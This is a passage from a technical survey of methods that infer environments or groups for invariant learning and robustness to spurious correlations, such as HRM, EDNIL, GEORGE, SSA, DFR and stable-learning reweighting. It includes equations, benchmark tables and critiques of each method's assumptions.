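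$$h_j(\psi,y)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(y-f_{\Theta_j}(\psi))^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

The algorithm chooses the regressions and their shares $q_j$ of the data to make the observed labels as probable as possible:

$$\min_{\Theta,\,q}\ -\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sum_{j=1}^{K}q_j\,h_j(\psi_i,y_i).$$

The method fits the regressions by expectation maximization, which alternates two steps. The first step computes the probability that each example belongs to each regression, and the second refits every regression with those probabilities as weights. After fitting, the method assigns each example to environment $j$ with probability proportional to $q_jh_j(\psi_i,y_i)$.

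Suppose there is one feature and two equally common clusters, with regressions $y=\psi$ and $y=-\psi$, and $\sigma=1$. An example with $\psi=1$ and $y=0.9$ misses the first line by 0.1 and the second by 1.9, so it joins the first cluster with probability 0.86. An example with $\psi=0$ is equally far from both lines, so it joins each cluster with probability 0.5. On a scatter plot, the data would form an X. Clustering by distance would cut the X into compact patches, whereas a mixture of regressions can recover the two lines.

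The prediction step takes these environments as given and learns a mask $M$ with one number between 0 and 1 for each feature. The predictor sees only $M\odot X$, the features multiplied by their mask values. A mask of zeros and ones would be hard to optimize, so each entry is $m_k=\max\{0,\min\{1,\mu_k+\epsilon\}\}$, where $\mu_k$ is a learned number and $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$. The loss in environment $e$ is

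$$\mathcal L^e(\theta,\mu)=\mathbb E\big[\ell(M\odot X^e,Y^e;\theta)\big]+\alpha\sum_k F(\mu_k/s),$$

where $F$ is the standard normal distribution function. The sum is the expected number of features with a non-zero mask value, so $\alpha$ sets the price of using a feature. The full objective adds an invariance penalty:

$$\min_{\theta,\mu}\ \mathbb E_e\big[\mathcal L^e(\theta,\mu)\big]+\lambda\,\mathrm{trace}\big(\mathrm{Var}_e(\nabla_\theta\mathcal L^e)\big).$$

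The gradient $\nabla_\theta\mathcal L^e$ measures how the loss in environment $e$ changes with the predictor's parameters. If the same parameters minimize the loss in every environment, all the gradients are zero at those parameters, and so is their variance. If a feature has a positive relation to the label in one environment and a negative one in another, the gradients point in different directions and the penalty grows. IRM's penalty instead measures the gradient in each environment separately, and only with respect to a single multiplier on the output.

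The rejected features, $(1-M)\odot X$, then return to the clustering step and the next round begins.

### What the theorems guarantee

Liu and colleagues' argument for mutual improvement depends on an assumption about any two training environments $i$ and $j$:

$$I^c_{i,j}(Y;\Phi^*\mid\Psi^*)\ \ge\ \max\{I_i(Y;\Phi^*\mid\Psi^*),\ I_j(Y;\Phi^*\mid\Psi^*)\}.$$

Here $\Phi^*$ and $\Psi^*$ are the true invariant and spurious features. $I_i$ measures how much the invariant features improve a prediction based on the spurious ones within environment $i$. $I^c_{i,j}$ measures the same improvement when the predictor comes from environment $j$ but the data come from environment $i$. In words, the invariant features help at least as much when we apply a predictor to another environment as when we apply it to its own.

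From this assumption they derive that the label's conditional distributions in the two environments are at least as far apart given only the spurious features as given all the features. The proof shows that the difference between the two distances equals $I^c_{i,j}-I_i$, so the theorem is largely the assumption restated. The assumption is still reasonable. In ColoredMNIST's original environments, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the first environment to the second is about 0.044 given colour alone and 0.039 given colour and shape, so leaving out the invariant feature makes the environments slightly easier to tell apart. But the theorem only compares using all the features with using exactly the spurious ones, so it does not show that a partly correct mask leads to better clusters.

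Theorem 4.3 shows that if the environments rule out every spurious feature, the prediction step finds the maximal invariant predictor. It also shows that if the algorithm already has that predictor, and the pool includes data from every possible environment, then some split both minimizes the clustering objective and rules out every spurious feature. The correct solution is therefore a fixed point of the loop. The theorem does not guarantee that HRM will reach this point from its starting guess, that there are no other fixed points, or that the loop will converge at all. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that even the clustering step has no convergence guarantee.

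The alternation can settle on a wrong solution. This happens, for example, when HRM clusters on shape and colour with a small $\sigma$ on the version of ColoredMNIST with 5% label noise, where EIIL failed. Shape is the more accurate feature there, so two regressions fit best if one follows shape and the other predicts the opposite, which reproduces EIIL's misleading split. The prediction step then rejects shape, so the next clustering step uses shape alone and produces the same split again.

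Where EIIL makes an assumption about its reference model, HRM's loop assumes that the spurious features dominate the first clustering. Some assumption of this kind is needed because pooled data alone cannot determine which features are invariant. HRM's assumption is more plausible in regression than with binary labels. In regression, two rules can be visible in the data as two crossing lines, whereas with binary labels any mixture of two rules can look like one noisy rule.

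### HRM on simulated and real data

In the main simulation, Liu and colleagues generated ten features, one of them subject to selection bias. They kept each candidate example with a probability that depended on how closely this feature matched the label's noiseless value. The strength of the bias, $r$, was 1.9 for 95% of the 2,000 training examples, so an example with a mismatch of 0.5 had a 20% chance of being kept. The other 5% had a weak bias in the opposite direction. The bias in the ten test environments ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

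| Method | Mean error | Spread across test environments | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.510 | 0.108 | 0.608 |
| EIIL | 0.507 | 0.102 | 0.613 |
| IRM with true labels | 0.456 | 0.015 | 0.472 |
| HRM, one pass | 0.488 | 0.078 | 0.577 |
| HRM, full loop | 0.449 | 0.010 | 0.465 |

One pass achieved about a third of the full loop's improvement over ERM, so most of the improvement came from repeating the loop. HRM's slight lead over IRM matters less than its small spread, which indicates that HRM had almost stopped using the biased feature.

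The loop made a larger difference in a second simulation, where the label caused the spurious feature. In the hardest test environment, the error was 0.689 for ERM, 1.884 for EIIL and 0.392 for IRM. One pass of HRM scored 1.430, about twice ERM's error, but the full loop reduced this to 0.320. HRM can therefore recover from a poor first round, though it isn't guaranteed to.

The three real tasks were predicting who buys car insurance, who earns more than $50,000, and what a house in King County, Washington, sells for. For the insurance task, Liu and colleagues introduced a correlation between sex and buying insurance, then reversed it in the test data. For income, they defined ten environments by sex and race and trained on data from two of them. For house prices, they trained on houses built between 1900 and 1920 and tested on later ones. HRM did best in 16 of the 18 test environments, ahead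 of IRM, which was given environment labels.

For the house prices, IRM's two environments were the two decades of the training period, and pricing may have differed little between them. That fits the argument of the cats-and-dogs example, but the comparison does not show that HRM would beat IRM with well-chosen labels. Extra information also does not necessarily help HRM. When Lin and colleagues gave it the recorded side information that their own method uses, its test performance did not improve and sometimes got worse.

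### Kernelized HRM

HRM's mask can separate features only if they are in different columns, so it can't separate colour from shape in ColoredMNIST, because no pixel holds just one or the other. A neural network could learn a representation that separates them, but as training removes colour from that representation, the clustering step loses the information it needs.

*Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) solves this by running the loop on a fixed set of features. For each input, the method computes the gradient of an untrained network's output with respect to all its parameters. In a sufficiently wide network, training is approximately equivalent to linear regression on these gradients, known as neural tangent features. A singular value decomposition compresses each example's features into a vector $z_i$ of 10 to 25 numbers.

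The kernelized method, KerHRM, then finds a direction $\theta_{inv}$ in this space that predicts the label consistently across the current environments. Instead of masking columns, it removes this direction from each example before clustering again:

$$\psi_i = z_i-\frac{\langle z_i,\theta_{inv}\rangle}{\|\theta_{inv}\|^2}\,\theta_{inv}.$$

The features $z_i$ never change, so a direction rejected in one round is still available in the next. The actual network trains separately, with an extra loss term that keeps its changes aligned with $\theta_{inv}$.

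To test this, Liu and colleagues mixed the columns of simulated data with a random rotation, so that every column contained both kinds of feature. In a regression task with $r=1.9$, HRM's mean error was 3.90 on the original columns and 4.80 on the mixed ones, while KerHRM's was 3.66 and 3.38. In a classification task, the spurious feature agreed with the label in 90% and 80% of examples in the two training environments but only 10% at test. KerHRM reached 69.3% accuracy, HRM 48.8% and ERM 25.4%. Changing the number of clusters from two to five made little difference to KerHRM's accuracy, though the clustering converged much more slowly when the number was far from correct.

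On a version of ColoredMNIST with 20% label noise, KerHRM scored 64.8%, compared with 29.6% after a single pass and 28.2% for HRM. A rule based only on shape would have scored 80%. Over the rounds, the inferred environments came to differ more in how colour related to the label, and test accuracy rose too, as the theory of mutual improvement predicts. Liu and colleagues could verify this improvement only by experiment.

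KerHRM's main drawbacks are heavy computation and instability. *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*, the paper that introduced EDNIL, reran KerHRM ten times on similar data and found a mean accuracy of 58.0% with a standard deviation of 11.5 points. The best five runs averaged 66.1%. Because KerHRM requires so much computation, the paper used only 5,000 images for these runs and left the method out of its Waterbirds comparison.

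### EDNIL's multi-head network

EDNIL keeps the alternation but replaces the separate regressions with one neural network. The network has a shared body $\Psi$ and several output layers, or heads, each of which acts as one cluster. The probability that an example belongs to environment $e$ depends on how well head $f^e$ predicts its label:

$$P(e\mid x,y)=\frac{\exp(-\ell(f^{e}(\Psi(x)),y)/\tau)}{\sum_{e'}\exp(-\ell(f^{e'}(\Psi(x)),y)/\tau)}.$$

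The constant $\tau$ sets how sharp the assignment is. With cross-entropy loss and $\tau=1$, the formula divides the probability that a head gives to the correct label by the sum of these probabilities over all heads. Suppose one of two heads has learned to associate water backgrounds with waterbirds, and the other has learned the opposite. For a waterbird on land, they might give probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 to the correct label, so the image joins the second head's environment with probability 0.9.

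Three losses train this network. The first rewards confident assignments, which makes the heads differ. The second penalizes any dependence between environment and class label, to avoid the useless split by label that can also arise in EIIL. The third is the feedback from the invariant model $\Phi$,

$$L_{IP}=\mathrm{Var}_e\big(\mathbb E^e[\ell(\Phi(X),Y)]\big),$$

which grows when the invariant model does better in one inferred environment than in another. It discourages splits based on the features that this model already uses. The invariant model trains by IRM on the inferred environments, with more weight on those whose assignments are more confident.

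On Adult-Confounded, EDNIL reached 77.5% accuracy on the test set with reversed correlations, close to the 78.8% of IRM with ideal environments. Without the label-independence loss, the inferred environments were just the class labels, and accuracy fell to 41.3%, about the same as ERM's 40.7%. Without the feedback, accuracy was 72.5%, so the feedback helps, but less than the label-independence loss does. The feedback also has the same weakness as HRM's loop. If the invariant model wrongly relies on a spurious feature, it will steer the next split away from exposing that feature.

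EDNIL also did well on ColoredMNIST with 20% label noise. The two papers' scores on this task show how much the setup matters.

| Method | Accuracy in the KerHRM paper | Accuracy in the EDNIL paper |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.6% | 21.7% |
| EIIL | 54.2% | 63.1% |
| KerHRM | 64.8% | 58.0% |
| EDNIL | not tested | 75.2% |
| IRM with environment labels | 46.8% | 75.2% |

IRM's scores in the KerHRM and EDNIL papers differ by 28 points. In the KerHRM paper, IRM was trained on 5,000 images with the original environments, and no test data was used to choose its settings. In the EDNIL paper, it was trained on 50,000 images with an ideal split between images whose colour agreed with the label and the rest. KerHRM's win over IRM is therefore weak evidence about inferred environments in general. EDNIL's tie with IRM is stronger evidence because EDNIL's inferred environments nearly matched the ideal ones.

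The network needs little enough computation to be combined with large pretrained models. On Waterbirds, EDNIL's worst-group accuracy was 78.6%, compared with 72.8% for ERM, 68.6% for EIIL and 83.2% for IRM with ideal environments. These numbers are not comparable with most other Waterbirds results, because the training data included the balanced validation images, which makes the task easier. On SNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence alone often reveals the answer, EDNIL scored 54.5% where that cue was misleading, compared with 52.6% for ERM and 56.9% for IRM with ideal environments. Even ideal environments therefore improved on ERM by only about four points.

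EDNIL's settings were chosen using validation data that resembled the training data and had no group labels. Choosing EIIL's settings this way would mislead a user. On Waterbirds, EIIL's validation accuracy was 95.8% with a reference model trained for 500 steps and 94.7% with one trained for 100 steps, but the test results differed greatly.

### Forecasting, graphs and physical systems

*Time-Series Forecasting for Out-of-Distribution Generalization Using Invariant Learning* (Liu, Kamarthi and colleagues, 2024) adapts the alternation to time series with a method called FOIL. FOIL clusters time points using one regression head per environment, then reassigns each point to the most common environment among its neighbours in time. Without any information about seasons, it split weekly influenza data into two environments, one consisting mainly of winter and the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, and the other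 mainly of summer.

FOIL's mean squared error on these data was 1.047, compared with 3.974 for ERM. Most of that gain did not require environments, since RevIN, which only normalizes the series, reached 1.350. The clusters helped only when FOIL smoothed them over time, using the knowledge that neighbouring weeks usually belong together. Without the smoothing, FOIL did worse on all four datasets than with no environment inference.

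*A Unified Invariant Learning Framework for Graph Classification* (2025) uses a simpler clustering step. It learns separate stable and environmental representations of each graph, then groups the environmental ones by distance using K-means. Unlike HRM's clustering, this step doesn't use the labels, so the relationship between spurious features and labels won't necessarily differ across the resulting environments.

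Matymov and colleagues learn a probability distribution over transformations of the data, such as rotations or changes in the strength of a correlation, instead of clustering examples. Their method alternates between updating this distribution and updating the predictor. The user must supply the family of transformations, which requires some idea of what might be spurious. The objective is also puzzling because it minimizes the invariance penalty over the environments as well as the predictor. This favours environments that agree with each other, whereas EIIL looks for ones that disagree. Only a term that keeps the distribution close to a fixed starting point counteracts this preference.

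DynaInfer, the method in *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System*, has the strongest convergence result. It assigns each trajectory to the environment whose model predicts it best, retrains the models, and repeats. Unlike HRM's two steps, both steps reduce the same loss, so the loss never rises from one round to the next. Under a further condition, every decrease is at least some fixed amount, so the loss must stop falling after finitely many rounds. The method may still stop at a poor solution, and the proof assumes that each retraining finds an exact minimum, which neural network training does not guarantee.

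In experiments on predator–prey populations, chemical reactions and fluid flow, DynaInfer's assignments quickly converged to the true environments. With one base model, its mean squared error on the predator–prey system was 0.000079, compared with 0.000070 with true environment labels and 0.074 with random ones. With another, the error was nearly six times as large as with true labels. Assuming too few environments hurt performance, while assuming too many had little effect. The task is easier than finding spurious features because each trajectory contains many observations governed by the same equation, while an image in a pooled dataset has only one label from which to infer its environment.

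## Can groups be recovered by clustering representations or labelling a few examples?

HRM and its successors cluster examples by how the label depends on the features. A simpler approach is to cluster the representations that an ordinary network has already learned. A network trained to recognize waterbirds usually learns about the background too, so its representations of waterbirds may form two clusters, one for each background. An algorithm that finds those clusters has recovered the groups. If it finds other clusters, a person can label the background in a few images and use the algorithm to extend those labels to the rest.

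### GEORGE

In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) proposed a clustering method called GEORGE to address hidden stratification, in which a class contains unlabelled subclasses and a model does badly on one of them. For example, one chest X-ray model was much worse at recognizing a collapsed lung when the image showed no chest drain. Drains are a common treatment, so the model did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

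GEORGE first trains a network by ERM and records each example's activations in the penultimate layer, the numbers from which the last layer computes its prediction. It compresses these activations to one or two dimensions and clusters the examples of each class separately. It then trains a new network by group DRO, with the clusters as groups. It assigns validation examples to clusters and keeps the version of the new network with the highest accuracy on its worst cluster, so choosing when to stop requires no group labels.

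Standard clustering algorithms often missed small clusters, on which a model tends to do badly. GEORGE therefore tries two to ten clusters per class and picks the number with the best silhouette score, which measures how much closer examples are to their own cluster than to the nearest other one. In two dimensions, it then splits each cluster into five and keeps any piece that scores better than before and is not too small.

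Sohoni and colleagues give a reason to expect some separation between the groups. The last layer computes its prediction from the activations alone, so if waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water had the same distribution of activations, the model would be equally accurate on both. If accuracy is 97% on one group and 60% on the other, the total variation distance between the two distributions, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), must therefore be at least 0.37.

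They also prove a guarantee for a version of GEORGE that gives each example a probability of belonging to each subclass. To estimate the loss on subclass $c$, it averages the loss over the whole class with weights

$$w(x,c)=\frac{p(x\mid z=c)}{p(x\mid y)},$$

where $z$ is the hidden subclass. An example that is typical of $c$ but unusual for the class as a whole gets a large weight. If every subclass has its own Gaussian distribution in a known feature space, the algorithm can estimate these weights from unlabelled data. Its worst-subclass loss then approaches the best possible at a rate of about $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ examples, the same rate as with true subclass labels. The guarantee does not say whether a real network's activations provide such a space.

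### What the clusters correspond to

Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, the experiments included U-MNIST, where 95% of the 8s are missing and the task is to tell digits below 5 from the rest. The table describes the cluster that best matched each poorly served group. Precision is the share of the cluster that belongs to the group, and recall is the share of the group that falls in the cluster.

| Dataset and features | Group | Share of its class | Precision | Recall |
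|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-MNIST, ERM | Digit 8 | 1.2% | 54% | 74% |
| Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds on land | 5% | 19% | 91% |
| Waterbirds, ERM | Landbirds on water | 5% | 33% | 93% |
| CelebA, ERM | Blond men | 6% | 14% | 88% |
| CelebA, pretrained | Blond men | 6% | 93% | 68% |

On Waterbirds, about 51 of the 56 waterbirds on land fell in one cluster, but that cluster contained roughly 270 images, most of them from other groups. GEORGE still raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2%. This rose to 83.3% when the validation set used to choose the stopping point was left balanced instead of being reweighted to match the training set.

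These results are weak evidence for clustering in particular. On Waterbirds and CelebA, GEORGE reduced each example's activations to a single number, its position relative to the network's decision boundary. Sohoni and colleagues acknowledge that this comes close to picking out the examples the network got wrong, which is what error-based methods do. GEORGE also worked badly on CelebA, where it raised worst-group accuracy only from 40.3% to 53.7%, compared with 89.3% for group DRO with true group labels. Group DRO run on the class labels alone, or on random groups, did better there than GEORGE.

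Better features fixed the problem on CelebA. GEORGE's worst-group accuracy reached 87.3% when it clustered embeddings from BiT, a network pretrained on a very large image collection. But BiT made the results worse on the other datasets, and on the digits the 8s never got a cluster of their own. A user without group labels could not have known when to use BiT. The silhouette score was lower for the BiT clusters on every dataset, including CelebA, so choosing clusters by this score, as GEORGE does, would have ruled out the better ones. Compact clusters score higher, whatever their members have in common. CelebA portraits also vary in pose and background, and a clustering based on either could score as well as one based on gender.

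Some clusters matched subclasses that nobody had labelled. In 60% of runs on U-MNIST, GEORGE split the 7s into two clusters, and one small cluster often contained mostly 7s with a bar through the stem. An extra cluster like this does little harm, because it only requires the new network to do well on crossed 7s too.

ISIC, a collection of skin-lesion photographs, provided a more important case. Nearly half of its benign images contain a brightly coloured patch, and the clusters separated images with and without the patch almost perfectly. In 70% of runs they also isolated the benign lesions that had needed a biopsy. The ERM model's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one, was 0.957 overall. It fell to 0.922 when the benign images were limited to those without a patch, and to 0.875 when they were limited to biopsied lesions. Group DRO did not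 improve either of these lower figures, even with true labels, and Sohoni and colleagues suspect that these lesions are harder to classify. The clusters still helped show that the overall AUROC was misleading.

Clustering pooled data cannot determine which features are invariant. Group DRO learns shape if the clusters within each class follow colour, and colour if they follow shape. Shape is the right feature to learn for ColoredMNIST, but colour is the right one for MCOLOR.

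### Later ways of splitting the representation space

Le, Seifert and Schlötterer (2025), in *Invariant Learning with Annotation-free Environments*, infer environments from properties of an ERM model's representation space. On ColoredMNIST, their method matches an earlier one that needs a more restricted reference model, and performs about as well as methods that use environment labels. They call this result preliminary. Like EIIL's score on ColoredMNIST, it is poor evidence that the method detects invariance.

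Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, split each class by distance to the class centroids, the average representations. Their method, NSF, treats an example as part of the minority if it lies closer to another class's centroid than to its own. They analyse a model in which the label $y$ and the spurious attribute $a$ are each $+1$ or $-1$, and the representation is $x=(Ba,\,y,\,\delta)$. Here $B$ is the strength of the spurious feature and $\delta$ is noise. If $a$ matches $y$ with probability $\rho$, the centroid of class $y$ is $((2\rho-1)By,\ y,\ 0)$. A minority example, with $a=-y$, is closer to the wrong centroid exactly when

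$$(2\rho-1)B^2>1.$$

At Waterbirds' rate of $\rho=0.95$, the spurious feature only has to be slightly stronger than the core feature ($B > 1.05$), but at $\rho=0.6$, $B$ must exceed 2.24. The method therefore misses weak spurious features, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

NSF averages the means of the two parts of each class with equal weight to estimate where the class centroid would be if the attribute were unrelated to the label. It then learns to rescale each feature so that examples move towards these corrected centroids, which shrinks the spurious features. Finally, it trains a new last layer on equal numbers of examples from both parts. These steps take seconds once the ERM model is trained. Worst-group accuracy was 91.1% on Waterbirds and 84.3% on CelebA. On CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset, it was 70.2%, compared with 31.2% for ERM and 74.5% for group DRO with true labels.

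The Waterbirds score needs some caution because NSF learned its rescaling from the balanced validation set, though without group labels. The comparison table also lists JTT as using no validation group labels, but JTT's published scores depend on them.

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) builds the inferred groups into the network. Its neural classification tree starts with one node per class. After each round of training, every node splits into an "easy" child for the examples it classified correctly and a "hard" child for the others. At test time the network reports both a class and a path through the tree, so a user can see whether it treated an image as an exception.

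This is an error-based split, and Garg and colleagues calculate how well it should work. If the first model predicts the spurious attribute except with probability $\epsilon$, the minority share of its errors is

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho+(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

With $\rho=0.95$ and $\epsilon=0.02$, this is 72%, but with $\epsilon=0.1$ it drops to 32%. So if the model relies slightly less than fully on the shortcut, the hard branch can consist mostly of majority examples. In experiments, the hard branches captured 82% of landbirds on water and 73% of blond men. These figures are recall, and a branch with high recall can still be mostly majority examples, as GEORGE's clusters were.

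*ProME* divides the data using the model being trained instead of a separate reference model. It represents each class by a prototype, the normalized mean of the class's representations. An example's margin is its cosine similarity to its own class's prototype minus its similarity to the closest other prototype. After a period of ordinary training, ProME splits the examples at the median margin and continues training with an invariance penalty across the two halves.

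A median split cannot isolate a small minority. Waterbirds has 240 training images in which bird and background disagree, so even if all of them fell in the low-margin half, they would make up only 10% of it. The background would then match the bird in 90% of one environment and 100% of the other. This difference is usable and about as large as the one in ColoredMNIST, but an error-based split can produce a much larger one.

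ProME uses group labels from the validation set to refit the last layer of each saved version of the network, then keeps the version with the best worst-group accuracy after refitting. Its average worst-group accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best competitor using the same labels. The competitors' scores came from their original papers, so differences in experimental setup may explain part of the gap.

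### Clustering explanation heatmaps

Another option is to cluster explanations of the model's predictions. An attribution method such as layerwise relevance propagation produces a heatmap showing which parts of an image contributed most to a prediction. A bird classifier's heatmaps might highlight the bird in some images and the water in others. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) clusters these heatmaps, and a person can inspect each cluster and give all its images the same group label. *ExMap* uses the heatmap clusters directly as groups.

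Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested this under difficult conditions, using small datasets with very strong spurious correlations that also held in the validation data. They ran each correction method that needs group labels twice, once with true labels and once with labels from SpRAy.

SpRAy had difficulty with complex features and with severe imbalance between groups, so heatmap clusters cannot reliably replace annotation. The difficulty with imbalance is serious because these methods are most needed when the minority group is small. The most consistently effective method in the study, counterfactual knowledge distillation, did not need group labels. It generates altered images that would change the model's prediction and adds them to the training data to break the spurious correlation.

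### Labelling a few examples and inferring the rest

With clustering, we have to guess which attribute matters, but a few labelled examples can specify it. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2022) observe in *Spread Spurious Attribute* that methods such as JTT already need group labels for tuning. Their method, SSA, also uses these labels for training. It trains a network to predict the spurious attribute, labels the whole training set with the predictions, and runs group DRO on the result.

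The attribute predictor learns from both labelled and unlabelled images. On labelled images, it minimizes the usual loss. On unlabelled images, it uses its own prediction as the correct label when that prediction is confident enough, a technique called pseudo-labelling. SSA divides the unlabelled images into parts and trains a separate predictor for each part on the other parts, so no image gets its final label from a predictor that trained on it.

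Pseudo-labelling by itself favours the majority, because the predictor becomes confident about common groups first. SSA therefore sets a separate confidence threshold for each group so that all groups contribute about equally. In one CelebA experiment, the predictor had 494 labelled images, four of which showed blond men. With a single threshold, pseudo-labelling added 45,897 images of non-blond women and 712 of blond men. With separate thresholds, each group contributed between 501 and 716 images, and the predictor's accuracy on blond men rose from 67.8% to 75.7%.

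Nam and colleagues varied how much of the validation set had group labels and compared SSA with JTT, which uses the labels only for tuning. The table shows each method's worst-group accuracy.

| Share of validation set with labels | JTT, Waterbirds | SSA, Waterbirds | JTT, CelebA | SSA, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86.7% | 89.0% | 81.1% | 89.8% |
| 20% | 84.0% | 88.9% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
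| 10% | 86.9% | 88.9% | 81.1% | 90.0% |
| 5% | 76.0% | 87.1% | 82.2% | 86.7% |

Group DRO with labels for the whole training set scored 89.2% on Waterbirds and 88.5% on CelebA. SSA did about as well with a tenth of the validation labels, and lost only two or three points with a twentieth. On MNLI, SSA scored 76.5% with a twentieth of the labels, and group DRO scored 76.6%.

The Waterbirds results understate how many labels would usually be needed. At the 10% level, the attribute predictor was trained on 58 labelled images, six of which showed waterbirds on land. There were that many only because the validation set is balanced. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training set, so 58 images drawn at random from the training set would include none about half the time, and an annotator would have to label around 500 to expect six. CelebA is a fairer test because its validation set is as skewed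 as its training set. At the 5% level, the predictor was trained on 993 labelled images, eight of which showed blond men.

SSA's labels specify which attribute is spurious, information that the pooled data lack. If someone labels shape instead of colour as the spurious attribute, SSA would learn to predict from colour, so in principle it could solve both ColoredMNIST and MCOLOR. But someone must already know which attribute is spurious, and SSA cannot correct a wrong choice.

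### Retraining only the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR), introduced in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, uses a small labelled set directly and infers no groups. It rests on the surprising finding that ERM learns to recognize the birds in Waterbirds and fails mainly because of the weight the last layer gives to the background. A network trained on Waterbirds with ERM had 73.8% worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images but 93.7% when a plain grey background replaced the landscape. Even a network that had never seen a bird on the wrong background scored 94% on the grey images.

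DFR keeps all of the ERM network except the last layer, which it replaces with a new one fitted by logistic regression on a set with equal numbers of examples from each group. To build this set, it keeps every example from the smallest group and samples the same number from each of the others. It repeats the sampling and fitting ten times and averages the weights. On Waterbirds, the set has about 500 images, each with 2,048 features, so DFR limits overfitting with an $\ell_1$ penalty, which pushes most weights to zero. Without this penalty, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.7%.

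With the full validation set, DFR scored higher than SSA on Waterbirds (92.9% vs. 89.0%) and slightly lower on CelebA (88.3% vs. 89.8%). DFR needs much less compute, since it trains only one layer after ERM. However, it depends on good features. When the network started from random weights instead of weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, DFR reached only 53.9% on Waterbirds.

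The labelled examples should also be new to the network. When DFR took its balanced set from the training data, its worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 80.7%. It rose to 89.0% when the first stage of training left out the minority group. A network represents minority images it has trained on differently from new ones, so a last layer fitted to the old images works poorly on new ones.

*Last Layer Re-Training* does not report how DFR's benchmark accuracy changes with the number of labels, but *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) varied the ratio of minority to majority examples in the retraining set while keeping the total number fixed. Worst-group accuracy depended strongly on how much more balanced the retraining set was than the original training set. Retraining the last layer at a given ratio gave about the same result as training the whole network by ERM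 at that ratio. The gains therefore seem to come mostly from better balance. If so, the accuracy of DFR, which uses a perfectly balanced set, is probably an upper limit for versions without group labels.

Exact balance may be unnecessary, though. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) replaced the balanced set with an unequal allocation of the same size, and DFR kept its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA. When minority examples are hard to find, a user can therefore fill part of the set with common ones.

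Choosing which examples to label can further reduce the number of labels needed. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) introduced SELF, which compares a trained network with a version of it from earlier in training and selects held-out examples on which the two disagree. Annotators then supply only the class labels of these examples. SELF came close to DFR's accuracy with no group labels for retraining and less than 3% of the held-out class labels. Nobody has to name the spurious attribute, but SELF finds useful examples only if the two versions of the network disagree on examples where the shortcut fails.

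Delzer and Bender found that their skewed validation sets contained too few minority examples to tune settings reliably. With only eight blond men in a labelled set, one changed prediction moves the measured accuracy on that group by 12.5 percentage points, more than most differences between the methods being compared.

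## When can reweighting samples replace environments?

Stable learning weights the training examples so that the covariates (the input features) become statistically independent of each other, then fits an ordinary model to the weighted data. If bird and background are independent in that data, the background no longer helps predict the bird. Unlike the methods so far, stable learning doesn't sort examples into environments or groups, or look for examples on which a shortcut fails. Its weights depend only on the inputs, whereas JTT and LfF weight examples by a model's errors.

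In return, stable learning needs a strong assumption, which Kuang, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Prediction across Unknown Environments*, state as follows. The covariates $X$ consist of invariant features $S$ and spurious features $V$, and in every environment

$$P(Y\mid S,V)=P(Y\mid S),$$

with the same $P(Y\mid S)$ everywhere. Only the joint distribution of $S$ and $V$ may change. Statisticians call this covariate shift.

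The assumption removes the ambiguity in Lin and colleagues' theorem. If the label depends on the covariates in the same way in every environment, the best predictor on the pooled data is also the best predictor in each environment, and it does not use $V$. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, ERM would find this predictor without weights. Weighting can help when the data are limited or the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true relationship.

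### A signal that the model cannot express

Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be independent and equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the outcome be

$$Y=S_1+b\,S_1S_2.$$

A spurious covariate $V$ has no effect on $Y$ and equals the product $S_1S_2$ with probability 0.8 and $-S_1S_2$ otherwise. A linear model of $S_1$, $S_2$ and $V$ cannot represent the product, but $V$ is a fairly good substitute for it. Least squares therefore gives $V$ the coefficient $\mathbb E[VY]=b\,(0.8-0.2)=0.6b$.

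The three covariates become independent if each example with $V=S_1S_2$ gets a weight of $0.5/0.8=0.625$ and every other example gets a weight of $0.5/0.2=2.5$. All eight combinations of signs then have equal total weight, so $V$ equals $S_1S_2$ in half of the weighted data, and the coefficient of $V$ drops to zero. The table shows the mean squared error of both fits as the relation between $V$ and $S_1S_2$ changes.

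| How often $V=S_1S_2$ | Unweighted fit | Weighted fit |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (training) | $0.64b^2$ | $b^2$ |
| 50% | $1.36b^2$ | $b^2$ |
| 20% | $2.08b^2$ | $b^2$ |

The weighted model predicts worse than the unweighted one on data like the training set, and better when the relation weakens or reverses. An unweighted model that included the product $S_1S_2$ would predict better than both, because least squares would then fit $Y$ exactly and give $V$ a coefficient of zero.

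Weighting also wastes data. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples that would give about the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Here the weights average 1 and their squares average $0.8\times0.625^2+0.2\times2.5^2=1.5625$, so the effective sample size is $1/1.5625$, or 64%, of the original.

All pairs of covariates in this example were uncorrelated from the start. $V$ is related to $S_1$ and $S_2$ jointly but to neither alone. An algorithm that only removes correlations between pairs would have nothing to remove, and $V$ would keep its coefficient of $0.6b$.

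### How the algorithms choose weights

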